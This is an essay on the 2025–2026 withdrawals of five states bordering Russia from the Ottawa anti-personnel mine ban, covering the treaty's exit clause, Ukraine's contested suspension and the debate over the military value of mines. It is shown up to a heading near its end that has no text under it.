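# The 2025 withdrawals from the Ottawa landmine treaty and the durability of weapons bans

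## The 1997 landmine ban and its rules for leaving

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, citing the threat from Russia. All five were out by 20 February 2026. Hermon and Siekierski's *The Future of the Ottawa Treaty*, a study for Canada's Library of Parliament, describes these as the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. People who think about agreements on AI cite the withdrawals because such agreements would also be tested when a state that gave something up in a safer period began to feel threatened.

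The treaty is called the Ottawa Convention or Ottawa treaty, after the city where governments signed it, and also the Mine Ban Convention. Its members, the states it legally binds, are called "states parties".

### What the ban covers

Article 2 defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to incapacitate, injure or kill. Lawyers call such weapons victim-activated, because the person who sets one off is usually the person it hurts, and the ban covers only mines that work this way. Nobody checks who the target is before the mine explodes, so it is as likely to harm a farmer who steps on it as a soldier. It can also stay live for years after the fighting stops.

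Even so, armies have valued anti-personnel mines. Their main use in defence is to slow advancing infantry and steer it towards ground where the defender can fire on it, according to *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point.

The ban does not cover a charge that a soldier sets off by pressing a button, even if it causes similar wounds. *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (Wareham and Lodenius, 2025) gives the example of Insta, a Finnish company with a munition that a drone can drop but only an operator can detonate. Insta told Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, that the product complies with the convention. The ban also does not cover mines meant for vehicles, even those with an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine if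 someone tampers with it.

Negotiators fought over this definition. Maslen and Herby (1998), who were in the Red Cross delegation at the final conference, describe the dispute in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. Rules agreed in 1996 had covered only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, and the Red Cross feared that an army would claim some other "primary" purpose for a mine that plainly killed people. Austria, which wrote the drafts, removed the word "primarily". The conference also extended the definition to improvised devices that work as anti-personnel mines. It rejected an Australian proposal to exempt mines whose effects could be limited to combatants, partly because nobody believed that such a mine existed. An expert can mostly apply the resulting definition by looking at a mine's fuse.

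### A treaty without the great powers

The 1996 rules came out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty under which states negotiate limits on particular weapons. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them. In May 1996 a CCW review conference tightened the rules on how armies may use mines but left mines legal, although more than 40 states already wanted a total ban. States now use the same forum to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

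Canada then invited the pro-ban states to a meeting in Ottawa that October. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by asking every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Maslen and Herby recall that this surprised the governments present, and that only about 50 had publicly backed a ban by then. A core group of middle-sized and smaller states took up the work. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (Casey-Maslen, 2010) lists Austria, Canada, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa among the group's first ten members. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, pressed governments for a ban, attended the final conference as an observer, and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize.

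The voting rules mattered as much as the campaigning. At the final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could decide any matter on which states failed to reach consensus. Only states that had signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban could vote, so opponents could attend and argue but had no veto.

The United States came late to the Oslo conference and asked for changes. It wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula and a definition that would exempt some of its anti-tank systems, which contained anti-personnel components. When the Korean exception failed, it asked to defer certain duties for nine years, and the conference refused that too. Axworthy said the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation, according to the Arms Control Association's 1997 analysis, *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. Russia attended only as an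 observer and said the treaty "cannot be considered as universal", the Irish Times reported in *Oslo conference adopts draft treaty on landmines without US approval*. The conference adopted the text on 18 September 1997, 122 states signed it in December, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

The negotiators knew they were giving up universal membership. Australia argued for a treaty that could attract every state and suggested that this one might be a "permanent partial solution". A few months earlier, the Red Cross had argued that a ban could work without every state joining at the start. It cited the 1899 ban on expanding "dum-dum" bullets, which the vast majority of states observed even though two major powers had voted against it. Campaigners call this approach humanitarian disarmament. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty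 "Suspension"* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, defines it as a way of governing weapons that focuses on reducing the human suffering they cause.

The Mine Ban Convention requires each party to give up its mines even if its neighbours keep theirs, unlike a bargain between rivals, in which each side gives up a weapon because the other does. Every party bordering Russia therefore knew when it joined that Russia was free to lay mines. That had not changed by 2025, but these states had come to think a Russian attack more likely.

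### The duties, and what came of them

Article 1 commits each party "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help or encourage anyone else to do so. The quoted phrase comes word for word from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argue that its settled meaning covers war as well as peace. The drafting history supports this reading. Austria's first draft had a separate article applying the treaty in armed conflict and in peacetime, and the drafters removed it only because "never under any circumstances" made it redundant.

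One state, which Maslen and Herby do not name, tried twice to get an emergency exception. Its proposal at Oslo would have let a party lay mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security". The other participants rejected it because they thought any such exception would undermine the whole treaty. Article 19 also forbids reservations, the declarations with which a state joining a treaty exempts itself from parts of it. Several states tried and failed to soften that article for periods of armed conflict. A party that comes to feel threatened therefore has no lawful way to keep only some of its obligations.

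A party must also destroy its stockpile within four years of the treaty's entry into force for that state, though it may keep the minimum number of mines "absolutely necessary" for training in detecting, clearing and destroying them. It must clear its mined ground within ten years, but the other parties can extend that deadline by up to ten years at a time. Each party reports on its progress every year. Verification is weak by the standards of arms control. A majority of parties can send a fact-finding mission, but there is no permanent inspectorate, which several governments had wanted. Others, with the Red Cross, thought a clear prohibition mattered more, and some warned that intrusive checks would discourage states from joining.

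The treaty's results up to 2024 were large but uneven. By June 2017, 90 states parties had reported destroying more than 51 million stockpiled mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's official tally, *Stockpile Destruction*. By the end of 2015, 29 countries had cleared all the mined areas they knew of. Mozambique, once among the worst affected, finished that September. The number of countries producing mines fell from dozens to about a dozen, which Wareham and Lodenius credit largely to the treaty. Some states outside the treaty also moved closer to it. In a 2009 UN General Assembly vote on a resolution supporting the convention, no state was opposed and China voted in favour, while Russia and the United States abstained.

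Casey-Maslen records that four parties missed their stockpile destruction deadlines between 2004 and 2009. Ukraine had destroyed almost 1.9 million mines by 2017 but had not yet eliminated its stockpile.

### Five members on Russia's border

The five states that left in 2025 and 2026 had joined at different times and with different degrees of hesitation. Lithuania ratified in 2003, Estonia acceded in 2004 and Latvia in 2005. Poland signed at the first ceremony in 1997 but did not ratify until 2012, the year in which Finland acceded. The Lieber Institute article judges that Poland and the Baltic states seemed to face no serious or imminent threat of land invasion when they joined, and that they had the further comfort of recent entry into NATO. (Lithuania in fact ratified the mine ban a year before it entered the alliance.)

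Finland is the odder case because it has a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia and belonged to no military alliance until 2023. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Finland Mine Ban Policy* (2019) recounts that Finland first aimed to join the treaty by 2006, then put that off after a defence review in 2004. According to Wareham and Lodenius, both Finland and Poland waited until they were confident that their armed forces could find other means of doing what mines did.

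Finland and Poland both met their obligation to destroy their stockpiles, each destroying about a million mines. Finland finished in August 2015, almost a year ahead of its deadline, and kept some 16,000 mines for training. Poland finished in April 2016, more than a year early, and kept none, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Poland formally declares it has destroyed its anti-personnel mines stockpile* (2016). In 2014 Poland also co-chaired the treaty's committee on stockpile destruction with Norway.

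Finland and Poland kept destroying their mines for another year or two after Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. The seizure was not enough, at that stage, to make either country leave the treaty. Because they had destroyed their mines, withdrawing restored their legal right to have them but left both countries with very few. Finland had produced none since 1981 and Poland none since the mid-1980s.

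### Article 20

The convention has no end date, but Article 20 gives each party the right to leave "in exercising its national sovereignty". Treaties on the laws of war normally allow this. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*, a reposted legal commentary, points out that even the Geneva Conventions let parties leave, but several prominent human rights treaties do not.

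A state that wants to leave must notify all the other parties, the UN Security Council and the UN Secretary-General, who acts as the treaty's depositary, or official record-keeper. The notice must include "a full explanation of the reasons motivating this withdrawal". The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice, unless the state is engaged in an armed conflict on that day, in which case the treaty binds it until the conflict ends. The United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), the official notice of one of the five withdrawals, records receipt on 27 June 2025, gives 27 December as the date of exit, and quotes the armed-conflict condition in full.

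No other state has to consent to a withdrawal, and nobody rules on whether the reasons are good enough. Austria's first draft looked stricter. It set a notice period of only 90 days, but it would have required a departing state to decide that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", the same test as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The negotiators dropped the test and kept only the duty to explain. In a legal commentary cited by the Lieber Institute article, Casey-Maslen concludes that the reasons need not be "well founded or objectively reasonable". In principle, a government could leave because it had changed its mind about mines.

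The importance of that change is easy to overstate. The chemical weapons test also leaves the judgment to the departing state, since it concerns events that the state itself "regards" as a danger to its supreme interests. The stricter wording would have required a government to declare an emergency in public, which might embarrass one with a weak justification, but it would have been little obstacle to the five withdrawing states. Lithuania's notice, for example, described Russia as an "existential threat" to its neighbours, which would meet either test.

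The armed-conflict condition is much stronger, and it was a compromise. At the first drafting meeting, in Vienna in February 1997, some states wanted no right of withdrawal, since a government might use it during a war, when the ban mattered most. Others wanted a simple exit clause like Austria's. Mexico proposed letting a state leave, but not while it was fighting, a rule borrowed from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. After long negotiation at Oslo, states included that idea in the final text. The United States had wanted something close to the reverse, a clause letting a party withdraw when its superior national interests were under threat.

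Under the compromise, a state that fears an invasion can leave for any reason it gives, but a state that has been invaded cannot leave until the war is over. This is why Ukraine, at war with Russia, announced in 2025 that it was "suspending" the convention, a step the text does not mention. The drafters wanted to stop states from abandoning the ban during a war, but their rule also gives a government that thinks it may one day need mines a reason to leave early, because it has to withdraw at least six months before any fighting starts.

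Before 2025 only Eritrea had tried to withdraw under Article 20, and its motives had little to do with defence against a neighbour. It missed its clearance deadline at the end of 2020 and had filed no annual report since 2014. In June 2023 the other parties sent it a formal request for clarification, the first in the convention's history, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2023* (2023). Eritrea responded on 21 June with a notice of withdrawal, saying that UN experts had been gathering unauthorised information that could threaten its national security. The six-month waiting period gave it time to reconsider, and on 2 October it took the notice back "after consultation with the relevant authority", without further explanation. The other parties later extended its clearance deadline to the end of 2027, but Eritrea reported no clearance for 2024, according to Mine Action Review's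 *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025).

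## How five states withdrew and Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty, 2024 to 2026

### Lithuania leaves the cluster munitions ban

Before any of the five left the Mine Ban Convention, Lithuania left the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bomblets over an area. Its exit clause works like Article 20 of the Mine Ban Convention. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave on 18 July 2024, the government notified the UN on 6 September, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. In the *Statement of the President of the 12MSP on Lithuania's Deposit of Instrument* (2024), the convention's president called it the first withdrawal by any state from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

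Lithuania had never produced, stockpiled or used cluster munitions. In its notice, circulated by the United Nations, it said it had signed the ban on them in 2008 to set an example, hoping the region's other states would join. Few did, and according to the Lieber Institute article, Lithuania and Norway were the only NATO members bordering Russia to ratify the treaty. Lithuania added that a country outside the treaty, plainly Russia, had invaded Ukraine and was using cluster munitions widely there. It also argued that newer models with self-destruct features leave fewer unexploded bomblets, and its defence officials complained that membership made it harder to fight alongside allies who had the weapons.

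Before the vote, the defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, said it was very wrong for a country preparing its defence "to immediately say what capacity it would not use" (Lex International, *Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2024). This broader argument counts against every weapons ban, and eight months later Lithuania's government was applying it to mines.

Few people in Lithuania contested the decision. According to Articles of War's *When Security Prevails*, local human rights organisations stayed silent, the media did not debate cluster munitions, and nobody consulted the defence ministry's commission on humanitarian law.

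### From a joint recommendation to five exits

On 18 March 2025, twelve days after the cluster munitions exit took effect, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Convention. Finland had been considering the same step since at least December 2024 (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). On 1 April its president and senior ministers agreed to start preparing a withdrawal (Finnish Government, 2025, *President and Ministerial Committee on Foreign and Security Policy*).

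The governments meant to act together. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said that his country had made its own decision and then "sought to find partners who would follow suit". Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, wanted the region to decide "in solidarity and coordination". In the same statement, which Euronews (2025) reported, Pevkur said that Estonia had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines, although he was one of the four ministers who recommended giving up the ban.

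All five parliaments approved by large margins.

| State | Parliamentary vote | Notice to the UN | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66 for, 14 against | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107 for, none against | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81 of 101 members for | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157 for, 18 against | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
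| Poland | 413 for, 15 against | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The notice and exit dates come from the UN's official notices. Some secondary accounts get them wrong. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, for example, swaps the exit dates of Finland and Poland.

Latvia voted first, on 16 April, under an urgent procedure. The 14 votes against came from two parties, For Stability and Latvia First, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). No one voted against withdrawal in Lithuania on 8 May, but LRT's *Lithuanian parliament votes overwhelmingly to leave landmine ban treaty* (2025) records three abstentions and several members who sat in the chamber without voting, from groups that had criticised the plan. Estonia followed on 4 June, according to Sytas (2025) in *Estonian parliament votes to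 withdraw from landmines treaty*, and Finland on 19 June, according to Newsday. The lower house of Poland's parliament voted last, with three abstentions, according to Bereziuk in *Poland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*. Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, and prime minister, Donald Tusk, who came from rival political camps, both signed the act of withdrawal on 5 August.

Opponents of Finland's withdrawal made their case in a parliamentary debate on 19 June, recorded in *Punkt i protokollet PR 70/2025 rd* (2025). Veronika Honkasalo of the Left Alliance moved to reject the withdrawal. She said that the April announcement had surprised most members and that the foreign affairs committee had held only three expert hearings, mostly with military specialists. She also said that colleagues had called critics unpatriotic. Timo Furuholm, from the same party, argued that Finland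 did not need such an old weapon because it had NATO's mutual defence clause and nuclear deterrent. Minja Koskela, also of the Left Alliance, quoted an assessment in which the foreign ministry itself called withdrawal a "negative signal" at a time when others were challenging the rules-based order and warned that it could damage Finland's credibility in arms control.

The government therefore knew that leaving would damage Finland diplomatically, but judged that leaving was still worthwhile. It also had wide support outside the governing parties. Mikko Savola of the Centre Party, then in opposition, replied that the Defence Forces had assessed the question and wanted the mines, and that soldiers would lay them only in wartime and record where each one was. Honkasalo said that other opposition parties had asked for more money for demining and limits on mine exports, and had voted for the exit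 after getting neither. The evidence on the complaint of haste is mixed. The government put its draft bill out for comment for a month, and 42 organisations and six individuals responded, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government proposal on withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention submitted to Parliament* (2025). But the consultation opened more than two weeks after the government had announced its decision.

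### The reasons the governments gave

Article 20 required each government to explain its reasons in writing. Lithuania's explanation ran to more than a page, while Finland's was three sentences long and did not mention Russia. The United Nations' *Finland* (2025) refers only to a "deteriorated security policy situation" and the need to be ready for long and large-scale warfare.

The other four named Russia and dated the change to its war on Ukraine. In the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025), Latvia cites the full-scale invasion of 24 February 2022 as proof that Russia disregards its neighbours' borders. None of the five claimed that an attack was close. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said on the day of the announcement that the country was "not currently facing an immediate military threat", as Radio Canada International's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical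 security concerns* reported. The governments were worried about the coming years, and may also have been worried about whether their allies would defend them, although none of the notices mentions this. Liang points out that the joint recommendation followed American suggestions that the United States might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO members.

Several governments also objected that the ban did not bind Russia. At a meeting of the parties in Geneva on 20 June, Estonia (2025) argued that if a ban applies to only one side of a war, that side may still end up with a country full of the enemy's mines, while losing the chance to slow the invader with its own. Poland (2025) told the same meeting that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided." It also warned in its formal notice (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025) that hostile states could exploit the "military asymmetry" created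 by its own restraint.

The asymmetry was not new, but it mattered more to governments that had begun to fear an invasion. In *Statement by the Republic of Lithuania on the Withdrawal from the Convention*, Staniulis (2025) said that Lithuania had joined in 2003 hoping that disarmament "would be irreversible" and would help to secure a lasting peace in Europe. On this account, Lithuania had joined partly to make its region safer, and by 2025 it no longer expected membership to do that.

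Another reason for withdrawing was the freedom to choose weapons. In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Poland's Ministry of National Defence, 2025), the ministers asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice" but did not commit any of their countries to acquiring mines. Some governments later went further. Estonia had previously had no plans for mines, but by June it argued that they "could have a considerable role" in restricting an invasion (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Latvia claimed that mines combined with other weapons add something that no alternative can replace. Finland and Poland had joined the treaty on the opposite judgment, that other weapons could do what mines do.

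The governments also wanted Russia to notice. The four ministers said they were sending "a clear message" that their countries would use every necessary measure to defend themselves. Ruslanas Baranovas, a Lithuanian member of parliament, said before the vote that adversaries would now "have to think twice". According to a 2026 brief from ICDS, a defence research centre in Tallinn, this publicity was part of the policy, because the announcements might deter Russia and complicate its planning before anybody laid a mine. Preparing quietly within the treaty, for example by buying more mines that only an operator can set off, would not have had the same effect.

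### Leaving before a war

Article 20 offers another explanation, because it bars states from leaving the treaty during a war and had already kept Ukraine in. According to ICDS, the five states left "while they still had the opportunity to do so lawfully".

A state that has destroyed its stocks needs much longer than the six-month notice period before it can use mines, which strengthens the argument for leaving early. It also has to buy or make the mines and train soldiers to use them, and it cannot lawfully do any of this while it is a member. Lithuanian officials listed troop training among the benefits of leaving. Juha Hänninen, a Finnish member of parliament from the governing National Coalition, told the chamber that a country has to prepare and train in deep peace, which meant now at the latest.

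Even so, none of the five notices gives this reason. The case for it rests on the text of Article 20, Ukraine's example and a few remarks like Hänninen's. The armed-conflict rule gives a government that fears war a reason to withdraw before one starts, but it doesn't explain how strong that fear is or why the five withdrew when they did. The same logic applied in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and in 2022, and the five stayed in the treaty both times.

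### What the five promised to keep

Each government said it would keep obeying the laws of war. Lithuania was the most specific, promising to put fences, signs and warnings around any minefield, have the military monitor it, record where the mines were, and start clearing them once the fighting stopped. It also listed the treaties that would still bind it, including the 1996 CCW rules on mines.

Those rules leave mines legal, and customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have signed, does not clearly ban them either. According to the legal commentary reposted by Practice Source, a customary ban on anti-personnel mines is doubtful because China, Russia, the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea have stayed outside the treaty. The promise to respect the laws of war therefore limits how the five states may use mines but does not stop them from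 owning mines.

They also promised to keep paying for demining abroad. Lithuania leads a coalition with Iceland that supports mine clearance in Ukraine, and in December 2025 it cited this to the other parties as evidence of good faith (Lithuania, 2025). According to the Finnish Parliament, Finland provisionally set aside about €15 million for humanitarian mine action in 2026–30, roughly what it had spent in 2021–25. That keeps the promise but doesn't increase funding to compensate for leaving the treaty.

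### Norway stays

Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it remained in the treaty. According to the Lieber Institute article, Norway's foreign minister urged the withdrawing states to reconsider, saying that landmines "have no place in modern warfare". This is a disagreement about whether landmines are useful rather than whether Russia is dangerous.

Norway's past probably matters too. It helped lead the landmine treaty negotiations in the 1990s and is also a party to the cluster munitions ban, while Finland and Poland joined the landmine treaty late and only after long hesitation. Norway's land border with Russia is also far shorter than Finland's. Norway's decision to stay shows that a border with Russia was not enough to make a government leave, but one case is not enough to tell which of these differences kept Norway in.

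### Ukraine tries to suspend the treaty

Ukraine had a much stronger military reason to leave than any of the five, but no lawful way to do it. Liang records that as late as November 2024 Ukraine told the other parties it remained committed to destroying its Soviet-era stockpile, which still held some 4.3 million mines. It was receiving anti-personnel mines from the United States that same month.

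On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree that explicitly referred to "withdrawal", as reported in Ukrinform's *Zelensky signs decree on Ukraine's withdrawal from anti-personnel mine ban convention* (2025). By the time parliament voted on 15 July, the term had changed to "suspension", which means setting a treaty's duties aside for a time while remaining a party. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty* gives the result as 305 in favour and none against, with 40 abstentions. Ukraine's one-sentence message to the UN, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), announces a suspension from 17 July "in accordance with" the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out how treaties begin, operate and end. The message does not name the article Ukraine relied on.

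Ukraine's foreign ministry said in June that the present circumstances did not exist when the country joined the treaty and "could not have been foreseen". The suspension law cites a "fundamental change in circumstances", according to Ukrainian Military Pages' *Ukraine Officially Halts Compliance with Anti-Personnel Mine Ban* (2025). This is the language of Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a state leave or suspend a treaty if the circumstances in which it agreed to the treaty have fundamentally changed. The conditions are strict because almost any government could make this claim about a treaty it had come to dislike. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the duties that remain to be performed.

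Ukraine would struggle to meet any of these conditions. The commentary reposted by Practice Source points out that the negotiators foresaw war and wrote the armed-conflict clause to stop states from leaving because of one. It is also hard to argue that peace was an essential basis for a treaty whose purpose, as ICDS observes, is to restrain the use of mines in armed conflict. On the last condition, the invasion made the duty not to lay mines much harder for Ukraine to bear, but it did not change the duty Ukraine accepted in 2005.

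The other legal routes look no better:

- Russia's own use of mines cannot release Ukraine, because Russia never joined the treaty and so cannot breach it. Even if it had joined, Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention bars a state from answering a breach by setting aside the parts of a humanitarian treaty that protect people.
- Ukraine has an undoubted right to defend itself, but that right concerns whether it may fight. It does not loosen the rules on how.
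- A plea of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking a rule in an emergency, fails where the rule itself excludes it. The words "never under any circumstances" appear to do that.

The strongest point in Ukraine's favour is that the Mine Ban Convention does not mention suspension. The law on suspending treaties is less developed than the law on ending them, and ICDS says a suspension "may still be possible" under general principles, but it finds Ukraine's actual arguments hard to sustain. Most published legal opinion rejects the suspension more firmly. Mine Action Review calls the declaration "without legal effect", and Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic urged the parties to confirm formally that no state could suspend the treaty. The Lieber Institute article, written before the suspension, said that a Ukrainian decision to leave would be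 "entirely understandable" but still concluded that the treaty bound Ukraine until the war ended.

Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that several parties sent objections to the UN. In *Treaty President on the Statement by Ukraine to "suspend" operation* (2025), Tomiko Ichikawa, the Japanese diplomat who was the treaty's president that year, expressed "deep concern" while acknowledging Ukraine's security situation. The parties then took up the question at their annual meeting in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend. After what Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* calls "challenging negotiations", they affirmed in their final report that no state can suspend the convention or the duties it imposes. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that they also asked Ukraine to keep engaging with them.

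The parties cannot enforce that finding. ICDS notes that another party could try to take Ukraine to court, but would first have to show that the treaty lets a state sue over a breach that has not harmed it. The legal result is odd because Ukraine, which Russia invaded, may not stockpile anti-personnel mines, while the five states that withdrew may now do so even though none of them has been invaded. The finding also rules out suspending the treaty in wartime for the remaining parties.

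## The case against the withdrawals, and the record since

In December 2025 the treaty's parties rejected Ukraine's suspension but responded more mildly to the five states that were leaving lawfully. They expressed "regret" in wording that New Zealand and four other states called too weak. Abramson describes the departures as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Article 20 gave each state the right to withdraw, so the other parties could do little except object.

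A group of 101 Nobel laureates also appealed against the withdrawals, and Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, objected to them. When his office published a report on mines in June 2026, Türk said it was "deeply troubling" that mines still killed and injured people almost 30 years after the treaty, according to YubaNet (2026). Human Rights Watch called for action to reinforce the ban, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines asked more countries to join the treaty.

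The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which protects victims of war and promotes the laws of war, made the most detailed case against the withdrawals. Its staff argue that anti-personnel mines have little military value and mainly hurt civilians, and that leaving the treaty damages the law itself.

### Whether the mines are any use

If anti-personnel mines would barely slow a Russian attack, the five governments gained very little by leaving the treaty. The ICRC has argued since the 1990s that these mines have little effect, and its main evidence is still its 1996 study, *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the UN on demining, wrote most of it. Using only open sources, he reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines played a major role in the outcome. At best they had "a marginal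 tactical value" under demanding conditions. Officers from eight countries endorsed the conclusions at a meeting in Geneva in February 1996, and by August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had done so.

Blagden found few historical examples of anti-personnel mines doing what armies often say they need them for, which is to stop soldiers from walking in and clearing anti-tank mines. Where attackers cleared a path with rollers, ploughs or explosive-filled hoses, nobody had shown that anti-personnel mines made a difference, and infantry had sometimes walked through and accepted the casualties. Border minefields had not stopped infiltrators, and worked only when they were constantly watched and covered by fire.

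The study has some weaknesses. The ICRC had endorsed a total ban in 1994, two years before it published the study, and it invited officers to endorse the conclusions but kept no list of those who disagreed. In January 1994 it had convened a different group of military experts, who unanimously called the mine a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. The study also set a hard test, because few single weapons decide wars and a government may only need its mines to delay an invasion for a day. Blagden also noted that military researchers had barely studied what anti-personnel mines add to anti-tank mines. Without that research, the claim that anti-personnel mines are indispensable is unproven, though they may still be useful.

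Ten officers from eight countries reviewed the study in 2004, during the treaty's first review conference in Nairobi. They reaffirmed it and called the mines obsolete, like "the sword, the pike and the horse". But their report to the ICRC also drew a more modest finding from research done since 1996, that the mines do have a role, which an army can fill with new equipment or by using its existing weapons differently. This finding is easier to defend, and it makes the dispute partly about money and time, because an army needs enough of the substitutes. The officers thought the parties no longer saw a need for alternatives, because no party was known to be giving high priority to developing them.

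Mines can also hurt the army that lays them. The 2004 group cited Jordan, whose soldiers suffered significant casualties maintaining their own minefields, and the 1991 Gulf War, in which coalition troops had orders to avoid places where their own aircraft had scattered mines. *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (Tollefsen and Evans, 2025) describes a worse case from Vietnam, where Australian forces laid an 11-kilometre barrier minefield in Phuoc Tuy province and later lifted it. Its mines killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250, roughly a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war.

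In November 2025, after all five states had given notice of withdrawal, Tollefsen and Evans, who head two ICRC units that deal with weapons, argued that drones and ground sensors now monitor most of the ground that mines once guarded, and that precision weapons can close off one area and then shift to another. Clearing equipment has become faster, while the mines have hardly changed since the 1980s. A modern German anti-vehicle mine, the DM 22, needs no anti-personnel mines around it because of the way soldiers deploy it.

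Their argument about cost is weaker. They put the 2025 price of an American artillery shell that scatters mines at about $13,500, against around $2,000 for a commercial surveillance system. They concede that the two are not directly comparable. The shell is also a poor guide to the price of a simple mine that soldiers bury by hand. The ICRC's own 1996 study put the price of a mine at $3 and the cost of clearing one at $200 to $1,000, so most of the expense fell on whoever had to remove it.

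### What Ukraine shows

The war in Ukraine is the obvious source of newer evidence. Tollefsen and Evans say that Russian and Norwegian defence analyses of its first 1,000 days contain no significant evidence that anti-personnel mines gave either side a measurable advantage. They also admit that reports on the war rarely separate anti-personnel mines from anti-vehicle mines. Reports that combine the two would not show an advantage specific to anti-personnel mines.

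Mines in general clearly mattered. In *Stormbreak*, Watling and Reynolds (2023) reconstructed the Ukrainian attack on the village of Novodarivka in June 2023 from participants' accounts, captured documents and satellite images. Ukrainian engineers blasted two six-metre-wide lanes through the minefield. Vehicles in the first column got stuck in boggy ground, and Russian tanks picked them off. The second column strayed from its lane, and mines immobilised all its vehicles. Some infantry still reached the village, but the Ukrainians lost two companies' worth of equipment in the attack.

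The Russians then deepened their minefields from the 120 metres set out in their manuals to as much as 500, well beyond what the explosive charges could clear in one go. Ukrainian troops also changed their methods and lost far less equipment, but they advanced only about 700 to 1,200 metres every five days.

This is the best evidence that minefields can slow a modern army, and it contrasts with the ICRC's favourite counter-example, the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition forces crossed Iraqi minefields within hours. But the mines that Watling and Reynolds name are anti-tank mines, which the treaty has always allowed. Russian troops also covered their minefields with artillery, anti-tank missiles and attack helicopters, which fits Blagden's finding that mines need covering fire. Ukraine was also 85 per cent short of the clearing equipment it needed, according to reports cited in the Jamestown Foundation's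 *Ukraine's Slow-Moving Counteroffensive*.

Anti-personnel mines probably helped slow the Ukrainian advance. The Jamestown Foundation describes Russian launchers laying them in front of infantry who had already got past the anti-tank mines. Ukrainian minefield reconnaissance often relied on engineers working on foot, the soldiers these mines threaten most. None of these accounts measures how much the anti-personnel mines slowed the advance.

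Supporters of the mines make a larger claim. Verdirame, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a paper for the British think tank Policy Exchange, call them "extremely effective weapons" that strengthen defensive lines, funnel attackers into places where the defender can hit them, and slow an advance. They say mines helped Russia rebuild its positions in the summer of 2023 and helped Ukraine give up ground slowly. But they credit drones and artillery in the same passage, so their account doesn't isolate the mines' effect either. They also expect a war between Russia and NATO to be more fluid than the one in Ukraine, without a continuous trench line, which makes Ukraine a less certain guide for the five states.

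Serhiy Hrabskyi, a retired Ukrainian colonel, told the Kyiv Independent that anti-personnel mines are "purely defensive weapons". Verdirame and colleagues favour the mines but disagree with that description. They write that both sides in Ukraine also lay them behind enemy troops to cut off retreat.

Anti-personnel mines most likely add some delay to a well-defended minefield, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much. The five governments have not given one in their official explanations, and not all military opinion supported withdrawal. In March 2025, Droege and Brehm, two ICRC lawyers, argued that modern weapons had made the mines redundant, citing statements by the commander of Latvia's armed forces in January 2024 and the commander of Estonia's in December 2024.

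### Whether careful use would protect civilians

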